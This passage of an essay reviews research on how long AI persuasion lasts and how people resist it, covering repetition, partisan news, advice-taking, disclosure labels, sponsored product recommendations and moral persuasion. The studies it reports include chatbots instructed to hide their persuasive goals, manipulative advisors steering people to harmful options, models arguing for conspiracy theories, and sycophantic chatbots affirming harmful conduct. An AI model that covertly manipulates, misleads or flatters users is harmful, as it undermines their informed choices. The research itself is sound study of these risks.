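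Contrary to the formula, repetition didn't raise the peak but did slow the fading. It is as if each message restored the effect to the level that a single message can reach. If repetition works this way, daily contact worth 1 point, with a half-life of 4 days, would keep Dana between 0.84 and 1 point from her starting position, rather than 6.3. Constant contact would still hold an effect in place, as Hill and colleagues argue, but only the effect of about one conversation.

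Extra messages slowed the fading only temporarily. After eight weeks, 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded, whether they had received one message or three. But the experiment stopped after three messages, so we can't tell from it what happens when messages keep coming.

Whether the messages contain anything new also matters. Repeating an argument to someone who has already taken it in adds little and may only keep it fresh in her mind, while a new argument gives her something else to weigh. An assistant can draw on far more claims than a campaign can fit into its ads. If Dana hears about cheap charging in March, a tax credit in April and low repair costs in May, the effects could add up in a way that those of three ads with the same slogan wouldn't. None of the experiments covered here tested this over months.

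Earlier research on repetition is mixed. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on partisan news. In one, a second dose of like-minded articles polarized people further, though by less than the first dose had. Another found that repetition had no effect. The researchers' own experiment began with 7,393 Americans and used two surveys a week apart. In one or both surveys, participants read an article for or against legalizing marijuana, or one about grocery shopping. The researchers found evidence that the effect of a single short article could last for a week, but they couldn't tell whether two articles did more than one. They concluded that a proper test would need an unrealistic number of people.

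Accumulation is hard to detect in experiments. Suppose one article moves people by 4 points and a second adds 1 more. The number of people an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so if detecting the first article's effect takes 1,000 people, detecting the second's takes 16,000, and most of them would have to come back for every survey. The fact that few experiments have found accumulation is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

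Repetition can also backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which repeated messages about climate change exhausted people who already viewed scientific authority unfavorably and made them less likely to support action. People who viewed it favorably found the messages easier to read each time and became more supportive. Such effects could cancel out on average while the two groups moved further apart.

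The effect may sometimes also depend on having the AI available. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged news items before, during and after talking to a chatbot, in sessions over four weeks. The chatbot kept correcting their mistakes, and its influence may have grown over time. But when people then judged items without it in the same session, their accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points a week. Steady contact kept the benefit in place only while people were using the chatbot.

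Kalla's eight-week experiment comes closest to testing steady AI persuasion. Its result was near zero, so the effect on views of that policy built up only slightly, if at all, perhaps because the subject seldom came up.

### Years of the same news channel

Long experiments are hard to run, so much of the evidence on lasting exposure comes from news media. Baum and colleagues cite studies of large populations, including Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), that found people's attitudes and votes shift when they watch or read partisan media over time. These shifts are hard to reconcile with the small effects of single articles in experiments. A buildup of small effects could explain them, but Baum and colleagues warn that such population studies often can't separate persuasion from self-selection. A person who is becoming more conservative may start watching Fox News for that reason. Hill and colleagues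 also note, about an earlier study of Fox, that data on a channel that never goes off the air can't show how long its effect would last if it did.

In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla interrupted regular Fox viewers' exposure to the channel by paying a random group of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. According to CJR (2022), the sample of roughly 800 people reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% were Republicans. The researchers assigned more than 300 of them to CNN, which they watched for nearly six hours a week, and regularly quizzed them on what they had seen. According to a summary of the published study, *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, the viewers learned things and their attitudes became more moderate.

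A month of steady contact, about 25 hours in all, changed the views of committed partisans two months before a presidential election, when canvassers and ads hardly move such people. The change also suggests that their earlier attitudes depended at least partly on what they were still watching, and not only on their past years of Fox. But because the experiment replaced one channel with another, we can't tell whether the viewers changed because they saw more of CNN or less of Fox.

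The channels influenced viewers partly by choosing what to cover. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla call this partisan coverage filtering, where a network reports or leaves out information depending on whether it helps its side. One slanted report would have little effect of this kind, because viewers would hear the missing facts elsewhere. The effect requires a source that people rely on day after day. An assistant that always mentioned the running costs of electric cars and never their resale value could have the same effect on Dana if she asked nobody else.

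How long an assistant's influence on Dana lasts depends a great deal on whether she asks anybody else. PolitiFact quotes Broockman as saying that partisan media has power partly because its consumers don't want to watch alternatives. He had to pay people to change channels. In a campaign, people see the other side's ads without seeking them out, and those ads help weaken the effect of the last one. If Dana gets most of her information about cars from one assistant, less will push her back between conversations, and the effect of each push could fade more slowly than the experiments suggest. On politics, where news reaches her anyway, the rate should be closer to what the experiments found.

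### Choices that outlast the persuasion

A short-lived effect can still matter if the person acts before it fades. Hill and colleagues used county results from the 2000 election to test whether short-lived opinions influence real votes. Per viewing, ads from the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect on the vote as ads from the six weeks before that. Most of that effect would have been gone a week later, after people had voted.

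They estimate that Deborah Pryce, a Republican member of Congress from Ohio, gained about 2.2 points in 2006 from running more ads than her opponent in the last week. She won by less than one point, so an effect that fades by half in a day or two may have decided who held the seat for two years. In the 2010 race for governor of California, Meg Whitman outspent Jerry Brown by $140 million to $25 million, mostly on summer ads. Those ads kept her ahead until mid-September, but she lost in November.

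A campaign has to guess when to spend its money so that the effect lasts until election day. People tend to consult an assistant when they are about to decide, so its effect doesn't need to last. Suppose a conversation raises Dana's opinion of an electric car by 10 points and she signs the loan that evening. With a half-life of 22 days, the shift will fall to 1 point after about 73 days, but she will be paying off the loan for years. If the same assistant talks her out of an office job, her interest in office work may return by the summer, but someone else will have the job by then.

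Persuasion that lasts may not be the kind that gets people to act. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations full of information about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. In one of the studies, strategies that made people feel they had learned more also tended to change their attitudes more (a correlation of 0.85), but how much people felt they had learned showed no clear relation to whether they signed. Coppock found that information has the more durable effect on attitudes. So a conversation could get someone to sign a petition without lastingly changing their opinion, and the signature would remain.

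The same is true of money. In the Save the Children experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new donation four and a half months later, but the charity had kept the first donation. Likewise, we would learn nothing about Dana's loan from a survey that found Dana's opinion of electric cars back where it started.

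## Do people resist advice from an AI?

Dana will take out a car loan on her assistant's advice only if she accepts that advice, and psychologists have long found that people accept less advice than they should. The evidence comes from a simple experiment. A participant estimates something, such as the date of a historical event, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is how far she moves, as a share of the distance between her first answer and the advice:

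weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose Dana guesses that charging an electric car would cost her $100 a month. The assistant says $140, and she settles on $112. Her weight of advice is (112 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.3. It would be 0 if she had ignored the assistant and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) found that people give their own opinion much more weight than an adviser's, and Silvia Bonaccio and Reeshad Dalal (2006) found the same tendency in their review of the research. Advice typically gets a weight of around 0.3, meaning that people move about 30% of the way from their own estimate toward the adviser's. This may be because people overrate their own judgment or stay close to the first number they thought of. Yaniv and Kleinberger proposed that people know the reasons behind their own opinion but see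 only the adviser's conclusion. That explanation applies poorly to chatbots, which usually give many reasons.

This habit does more harm when the adviser is more accurate. If Dana and her adviser are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, giving the advice a weight of *w* multiplies her expected squared error by (1 − *w*)² + *w*². The best weight is 0.5, which halves the error, but a weight of 0.3 already reduces it to 0.58 of its original value. If the adviser's errors are typically half the size of hers, the best weight is 0.8, which reduces the error to 0.20 of its original value. If she still gives the advice a weight of 0.3, the error falls only to 0.51.

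A weight of 0.3 doesn't help skeptics much, though, because people can discount advice heavily and still move a long way. In the experiments on UK policies, AI moved people by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale. For someone who starts at 40 and hears arguments for a position at 100, that is a weight of only about 0.2. The advice experiments also mostly concern estimates that have a right answer, and there is no right answer to how much Dana should care about pay.

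### Are people gullible?

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more broadly that people are hard to persuade. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening did them more harm than good. In his account, people therefore evolved to be vigilant. They compare a claim with what they already believe, judge the arguments for it, and ask whether the speaker is competent and means well. He thinks this vigilance is why most propaganda and advertising fails, and why people err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

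If Mercier is right, AI should persuade people more easily of true things than of false ones, because true claims usually have better arguments behind them. But the checks he describes depend on what people know about the source. Dana knows that her brother hates electric cars and that a canvasser wants her vote. She knows much less about what her assistant wants, if it wants anything. She has seen it be right about recipes and bus times all year, so she may trust it about loans too, where she can't easily check its answers.

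Early research on computerized advice gave mixed results. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it predicted better than a human. They called this algorithm aversion. Jennifer Logg and colleagues (2019) found instead that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, an effect the researchers called algorithm appreciation.

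People's expectations may also affect whether they resist AI advice. IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* describes three experiments in which people whose expectations had been right so far tended to dismiss AI suggestions that contradicted them, often assuming that the AI was malfunctioning. People who had encountered something unexpected stopped trying to solve the original problem on their own. If so, Dana would be most likely to dismiss advice about nursing, which rarely surprises her, and less likely to dismiss advice about cars.

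### Do people follow a chatbot's personal advice?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. The researchers told them to treat its advice with caution. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% said they had followed it.

That figure looks less dramatic next to the control group, who chatted about their hobbies, because 59.5% of them also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Some participants may have said yes because it seemed the right answer, and others may have been advised to do what they already planned. The study didn't record what people intended before the conversation, so we can't calculate a weight of advice or tell whether people who "followed" the advice changed their plans at all.

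People were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which is some evidence that they did more than confirm their plans. They were no less likely to follow high-stakes advice, meaning advice that was consequential, hard to reverse or slow to carry out. Even among people who called their problem very severe, 62% followed the advice. People followed career advice less often than health advice (65% against 73%). These are correlations, and people with serious problems may have had different conversations. Still, the results count against the hope that people are more careful when the stakes are higher.

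Giving the chatbot personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. A later Google DeepMind experiment, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this. In it, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had each person's answers to a long survey about themselves, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had neither. After the first day, people were less willing to take advice from either personalized version.

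People were less willing to take advice from the version with memory even on the first day, when it had nothing to remember. This counts against the researchers' suggestion that people may be put off by a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. The researchers note that both personalized versions had different instructions from the third, which may explain the gap. So the experiment doesn't show that knowing a person makes a chatbot's advice less welcome.

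Over the week, willingness to take the chatbot's advice rose a little with each session in all three groups, and so did ratings of its competence. By the end, people felt more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. In two of the three groups, they had also become less comfortable asking other people. If that happens to Dana, she will hear less from her brother, who is one of the people most likely to catch a bad recommendation. The study lasted only five days. Everyone in it used a chatbot, so some of these changes may come from answering the same questions repeatedly.

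### Why people may argue less with a machine

When Dana's brother tells her that electric cars are a mistake, she argues with him and, in doing so, thinks of new reasons for wanting one. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung on whether people do the same with an AI. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, with a language model that always argued against their view. The researchers told some participants that the model was another person.

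People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They also changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people described an AI's position as fixed, or said that an AI can't really hold an opinion. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in arguing with an AI they couldn't persuade.

Three variations support the explanation that the AI's advantage over a human depends on people choosing not to argue. The advantage shrank when the researchers told people that the AI could change its mind, and also when they asked people to try to persuade it. When people read a message that they couldn't answer, the AI had no advantage.

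By contrast, PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports on experiments by Boissin and colleagues (2025) in which an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognized it as an AI. The subject may explain the difference. People may argue about morning exercise partly for fun, and arguing with a machine is less fun. With a conspiracy theory, the facts the AI presents may matter so much that it hardly matters whether people know it is an AI. Nobody has tested both subjects in one experiment, so this is only a possible explanation.

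People are sometimes right to think that an AI won't change its answer. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to check a language model's answer to a business problem by challenging it. The model defended its original answer more strongly as they pushed harder. But in Tomaino's account, arguing protects people through its effect on them, so Dana could benefit from telling her assistant why she wants an office job even if its reply never changes.

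### What strengthens resistance

People can resist an AI much better if they know it is trying to persuade them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group received no notice. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and throughout the conversation. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would take, its method and an order to hide its goal.

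The label had no effect on how far people's views shifted. This matters for policy because the European Union's AI Act has required companies since August 2026 to tell people when they are talking to an AI. The label seems to have made no difference because at least 98% of people in the group without it already knew they were talking to an AI. People did learn something new from the instructions, and the shift in their views fell by half.

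Gallegos, Shani and colleagues found earlier that labeling written messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive either (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025).

A general warning can make an AI less persuasive, even if it doesn't reveal a particular chatbot's instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of 3,208 Americans a few sentences before a political conversation with an AI. The text explained that someone can instruct a language model to persuade, and that it may present only one side. Such warnings cut the change in people's views by about 48%, or roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for made no clear difference. The warnings didn't detectably reduce people's general trust in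 AI.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of accusing ChatGPT of political bias. They told some of their 2,144 American participants that it had learned from sources that favored the opposing party. The strongest version of the accusation added a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

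| What people learned beforehand | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| They are talking to an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | None detected (13.1 points, against 12.6 without a label) |
| The AI's goal and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | About half (6.3 points) |
| AI models can persuade and be one-sided (Orchinik and Rand) | 46% less |
| ChatGPT is biased against their party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 28% less |

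Arguing may partly explain the resistance. People who saw the strongest accusation of bias wrote and argued more, and people who saw the chatbot's instructions reported more counterarguing. This fits Tomaino's account, although neither experiment can prove that the arguing caused the resistance.

These results give skeptics a good reply to the laboratory studies. Many of those studies concealed the AI's purpose, and people who know the purpose shift much less. But even people who had read the chatbot's instructions shifted by 6.3 points, about as much as professional canvassers moved people in a separate experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that people may get used to notices disclosing an AI's purpose and that a dishonest campaign could write a misleading one.

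If an ordinary assistant favors new cars because of an accident of training, it has no instruction to disclose. Only a general warning could help Dana, and nobody knows how long that warning would keep working if she saw it every day.

### Does resistance stop the right things?

Resistance helps Dana only if it stops bad advice more than good advice. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, it stopped some good advice. Every participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT had instructions to correct it truthfully. Without a warning that ChatGPT was biased, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning.

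A warning that makes people equally wary of good and bad advice can leave them worse off. Suppose the assistant gives Dana ten suggestions, nine that would each save her $100 and one that would cost her $500. If she follows them all, she gains $400. If a warning makes her half as likely to follow each one, she gains $200 on average. Such a warning helps her only if the advice as a whole does more harm than good. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether their warning also makes people less likely to follow accurate advice, and they name this as a question for later research.

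Costello and colleagues tested more directly whether people can tell good arguments from bad. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had an AI argue for or against it. About 90% of the theories were false. If Mercier's checks work well in such conversations, the AI should have had much more success arguing against the theories than for them.

| AI model | Change when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) |
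|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with orders to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

Except for the version told to be truthful, the models misled people about as well as they corrected them. In the first two experiments, people rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger than the correcting AI's and said it gave them more new information. That may be partly because it supported an idea they already found plausible. The experiments had no control group without a persuasive conversation, but earlier studies of this kind found almost no change in such groups.

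The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people shifted their belief by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, but only 7% did when it argued for it. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford is similarly reassured that someone who hears one side will probably hear the other. But the researchers supplied the correction immediately, whereas Dana would have to find one herself.

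People were also more careful about what they would say in public, perhaps to protect their reputations. After the AI argued against a theory, the share willing to post in support of it fell by about 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, that share rose by only about 9 points, and the rise could be due to chance. Dana's conversations about her job and her car are private, so this kind of caution wouldn't help her much.

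People also can't count on noticing false statements. In the experiments on UK policies, they could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. This is a serious problem for Mercier's argument as applied to AI, because people can be good at rejecting claims that conflict with what they know and still believe plausible fabrications about subjects they know little about.

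Checking each fact wouldn't be enough either, because a true fact can mislead when the AI leaves out the context. Claude raised belief in conspiracy theories by at least as much as Grok and Gemini did, with far fewer false claims (41%, against 82% and 89%). In the first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favor of a theory raised belief by about 11 points.

The AI's developers had more control over whether listeners were persuaded than the listeners did. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to argue for a conspiracy theory, it usually argued against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. This result is encouraging, but participants who talked to a different model didn't have the protection that GPT-5.2 provided.

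Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while party, age and religion made no clear difference. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026), which followed people through repeated conversations, also linked trust in AI to larger changes of opinion, although people's convictions tended to stay near where they began. Frequent AI users were harder to persuade in the conspiracy experiments, but Luettgau and colleagues found that experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow personal advice. Experience with AI may make people more skeptical of its arguments but not of its advice.

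People can also keep repeating an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) describes an experiment by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute in which people made simulated medical diagnoses with help from an AI. The participants followed its advice even when it was wrong, and kept making the same errors after the researchers took the AI away.

### Influence that gives people nothing to resist

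People are most suspicious of advice that contradicts them, so they can easily accept flattery. Stanford (2026) reports on experiments in which chatbots affirmed what users had done in personal conflicts, sometimes even when it was harmful or illegal. Users became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, and they preferred the agreeable AI. If Dana already half wants the new car, she has no reason to object to an assistant that praises her taste.

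An AI can also influence people without giving them advice. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favoring one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards. Most didn't notice that the assistant was slanted.

Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. A slanted writing assistant fits neither description neatly, because it needn't deceive anyone and it offers the writer convenient phrases to accept rather than reasons to believe something.

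This may be the reverse of the arguing that Tomaino describes. When Dana argues with her brother, she comes up with reasons for her own view and becomes surer of it. Suppose she asks the assistant to help her write to a friend about whether to leave nursing, and it suggests "I would miss my patients too much." If she keeps the sentence, she has given, in her own name, a reason for staying that she might not have thought of herself.

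Warnings may not help much here. In later co-writing experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, telling people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its effect on their opinions. A person who knows that a chatbot is meant to persuade her can argue with it, but it is harder to argue with a sentence she has just written herself. The specialists who worked with a secretly slanted AI agent were in a similar position, and few mentioned it when they explained their choices.

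## Are tastes, purchases and moral values easier to move than political opinions?

Over the year, Dana changed her mind about her job, her car and rent control, and only rent control is political. People mostly ask assistants about things other than politics, and increasingly about shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites figures showing that 30% to 45% of US consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. But most of the evidence that persuasion is weak comes from partisan politics. Party labels and months of news coverage protect people's political opinions, whereas Dana has no party label to guide her choice of fitness tracker.

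### Close choices and settled habits

People often have no firm view about a purchase, and the options may seem almost equally good, so a small change in how they rate them can change what they buy. Suppose Dana rates two fitness trackers 6.0 and 5.8 out of 10, and two presidential candidates 8 and 2. An assistant praises the lower-rated option in each pair, which raises her rating of it by half a point. She now rates the second tracker 6.3 and buys it. She rates the second candidate 2.5 and still votes for the first.

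So we should expect AI to change purchases more easily than votes, even if it has no more power over what people like. And a large effect on purchases could come from a tiny effect on preferences.

Habit, experience and price are also reasons to expect small effects. Dana buys the same coffee every week without thinking about it, so there is no moment at which advice could change her mind. She knows how it tastes, which is more convincing than any description of another brand. Praise also doesn't make an expensive brand cheaper. Habit and experience matter much less when she buys her first electric car, though price may matter more.

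### How little TV ads change what people buy

The skeptics' best evidence outside politics is about advertising. American companies spent $66 billion on TV ads in 2019. If even that much advertising barely changes what people buy, a chatbot's recommendation may not matter much either.

*TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated how TV ads affected the sales of 288 brands of packaged consumer goods, such as soft drinks. Companies may advertise most where people already want to buy, which would make the ads look more effective than they are. To avoid this bias, the researchers used variation in advertising that came from how stations sell airtime. Companies buy as much as 80% of it well in advance, often in bulk, so the number of ads in a city in a given week depends partly on which slots were available and what they cost. The study covers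 far more brands and places than any experiment has, although the ads were not randomly assigned.

The researchers found that the median brand's advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales when advertising rises by 1%, was 0.014. If a coffee brand sells a million packs a year and runs 10% more ads, its sales rise by about 0.14%, or 1,400 packs. Doubling its advertising would multiply sales by 2^0.014, or about 1.0097, which is about 9,700 more packs. At a profit of $2 per pack, doubling the ads is profitable only if the extra ads cost less than about $19,400.

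Older studies had found larger effects. The table shows what each estimate implies for a company that doubles its advertising.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Rise in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of earlier published studies | Above 0.15 | More than 11% |
| Experiments on established products in the 1980s (Lodish and colleagues) | 0.05 | 3.5% |
| Shapiro and colleagues, mean | 0.023 | 1.6% |
| Shapiro and colleagues, median | 0.014 | 1.0% |

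The earlier averages may be too high because journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. Two thirds of the new estimates were not distinguishable from zero. Shapiro and colleagues estimate that the last week's worth of ads cost more than it earned for more than 80% of the brands. Only a third of brands were more profitable with their TV ads than they would have been with none.

This is strong evidence that more ads for a familiar product do little. Most shoppers already know whether they like Coca-Cola, much as most voters in 2020 already knew what they thought of Donald Trump. But the study measures sales for up to a year after an ad, so it would miss any taste for Coca-Cola that people formed over decades of advertising. It also provides little evidence about products that people have never tried.

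### Why the effect of an ad is hard to see

Many companies can't tell whether their ads work. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzed 25 large field experiments on digital ads by US retailers and brokerages. In the median experiment, the confidence interval for the return on ad spending was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign with an estimated return of 25% could have lost 25% or gained 75%.

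Ad returns are hard to measure because most people buy nothing from a given store in a given week, while a few spend a lot. In an earlier version of their paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) work through a typical campaign. It costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each dollar of sales as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the ads must raise sales by 35 cents per person. Average sales are $7 per person, but the standard deviation is $75.

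If the retailer shows the ads to 100,000 people and compares them with 100,000 others, the standard error of the difference is 75 × √(2/100,000), or about 34 cents, which is about as large as the effect. With a million people in each group, the standard error falls to 11 cents and the effect becomes clear. A campaign that raises sales by 5%, which any retailer would welcome, is therefore likely to look useless in an experiment on 200,000 people.

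This weakens the skeptical argument in one way, because an ad may have paid for itself even if an experiment found no effect. But it doesn't show that ads are powerful. Shapiro and colleagues checked that their results weren't due to a lack of data, and an average over 288 brands is much more precise than an estimate for one. Even the successful campaign in the example changes spending by only 35 cents per person.

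Researchers can avoid much of this noise in experiments on AI advice by recruiting people who are about to make a choice and recording what they choose.

### When a chatbot has something to sell

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran an experiment with 2,012 people who often read e-books. Each participant browsed a real catalog of Kindle books and picked one to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

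| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

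The last column shows the average score across people. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

The chatbot influenced people's choices mainly through what it said about the books. Talking to a chatbot had little effect by itself, as did putting the sponsored books first. The persuasive chatbot raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points compared with the neutral one, a much larger effect than any chatbot had on voters' choice between presidential candidates. The five models were about equally persuasive.

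The labels lowered the share by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. In the political experiments, by contrast, telling people about the AI's purpose cut its effect by up to half, possibly because people who already hold a view on a tax can defend it once they know someone is attacking it. Someone with no view on which novel to read has nothing to defend.

Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The researchers take this as a sign that persuaded people really wanted the books they had picked. A rough calculation supports part of that claim. The chatbot changed the choice of at least 34 people in 100. If none of those people had cared about their new book, the share of all participants who kept their book would have dropped from about 35%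 to about 23%, but no group fell that low.

But about two thirds of participants gave up their book for a dollar, including those who had used the search page. Most of them apparently didn't want any of the books very much. The chatbot could easily change which book they picked because the choice mattered little to them, as with Dana's two fitness trackers. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. Most of those who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

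### Purchases and personal conflicts

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared purchases with decisions that people might care about more. Its 233 participants considered either imaginary purchases or imaginary emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options, talked to either a neutral AI advisor or a manipulative one with a hidden goal, and then rated the options again.

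People with the manipulative advisors switched to a harmful option in about 60% of purchases and 42% of emotional decisions. The researchers conclude that people are easier to sway about money, perhaps because they trust an AI to be objective about it but rely on their own intuition about relationships.

People who talked to the neutral advisor also switched to harmful options, in 13% of emotional decisions and in either 28% or 36% of purchases (the paper gives both figures). Subtracting these rates leaves a manipulation effect of roughly 25 to 35 points on purchases and 29 on emotional decisions. So the manipulation may have worked about equally well on both, with people more likely to make harmful purchase choices even without it. All the decisions were hypothetical, so participants faced no real consequences.

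Instructing the advisor to promote a particular option was enough to get people to switch, and giving it a list of psychological tricks made little difference to how often they did.

This matters more now that assistants carry ads. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google put ads in its AI search summaries on desktop in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. It also describes a study by Wu and colleagues of 23 leading models. When an operator nudged them to favor a sponsor, most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

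Users can defend themselves by adding a short request to their question. In the new paper's tests, this made ten open-source models recommend the sponsored option 47 times less often on average, and two OpenAI models stopped recommending it altogether. If Dana asks for a table that compares all the flights, it is much harder for the chatbot to leave out the cheaper one. But she has to think of asking, and most people in the book experiment didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them.

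### What shoppers do after asking an assistant

In everyday use, an assistant competes with search engines, reviews and the rest of the store. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, followed people who had agreed to let a research panel record their browsing and chatbot conversations. They looked at answers that recommended a specific product at one of 20 large retailers to people who hadn't visited that store in the past week.

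Only about 2 in 100 of these answers led to a visit to the recommended product's page within a day, though that was a hundred times the same people's rate in earlier weeks, when they visited such a page 0.02 times per 100 answers.

Among people who looked at products in the store that day, 44% viewed one the assistant had named. When the researchers substituted an answer someone else had received to a similar request, the match rate fell to 1.5%. The shopper had already mentioned the product in only 8% of the matches, so the assistant usually named it first.

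But people might have reached the same page without the assistant. If Dana asks for a waterproof tracker under $80, a search engine might find her the same one, and another shopper's similar request may have left out those details. The researchers suggest a better test, which would randomly choose which of several suitable products the assistant names. They work for a company called Scrunch AI. Their study measured visits, not purchases, and shoppers kept looking at other products once they reached the store, so the shoppers hadn't simply accepted the recommendation.

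Randomized trials in online stores show that chatbots increase sales. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a chatbot that answered shoppers' pre-purchase questions raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), Tannenbaum tested his own company's sales chatbot on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors, a sample large enough to detect an effect despite the noise that Lewis and Rao describe. The chatbot raised revenue per visitor by 10%. In both studies, the chatbots sold about as much as human staff did.

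These effects are much larger than what a brand gains by doubling its TV ads, but the visitors were already in the store. Someone who wants a sofa but can't tell whether it fits through the door will buy it once a chatbot gives her the measurements. The store would otherwise have lost that sale, but she already wanted the sofa. Sales figures can't separate customers like her from people the chatbot talked into buying something.

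Resistance to buying from a machine may also be fading. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals in which telling customers at the start that they were talking to a bot cut purchases by about 80%. His own chatbot introduced itself as an AI and still did as well as the staff. The two studies involved different products and customers, so the comparison only hints that resistance has declined.

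### Moral values

We might expect moral values to be the hardest thing to change, but *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives arguments on both sides. People often base moral judgments on emotion, and they think machines have none, so a chatbot's reasoning may not persuade them. But people also resist moral arguments because they suspect the speaker of a hidden agenda, and they may suspect a machine less.

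The researchers made two versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. One argued from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person. The other argued from outcomes, so that harming one person could be right if it saved several. In the first experiment, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and answered again, and two weeks after that they answered alone again. Causing harm led to a better overall outcome in half of the dilemmas but not in the rest. The researchers compared each person's answers to the two kinds of dilemma to score their attachment to rules and to outcomes separately.

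| Difference between the two groups (standard deviations) | After the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
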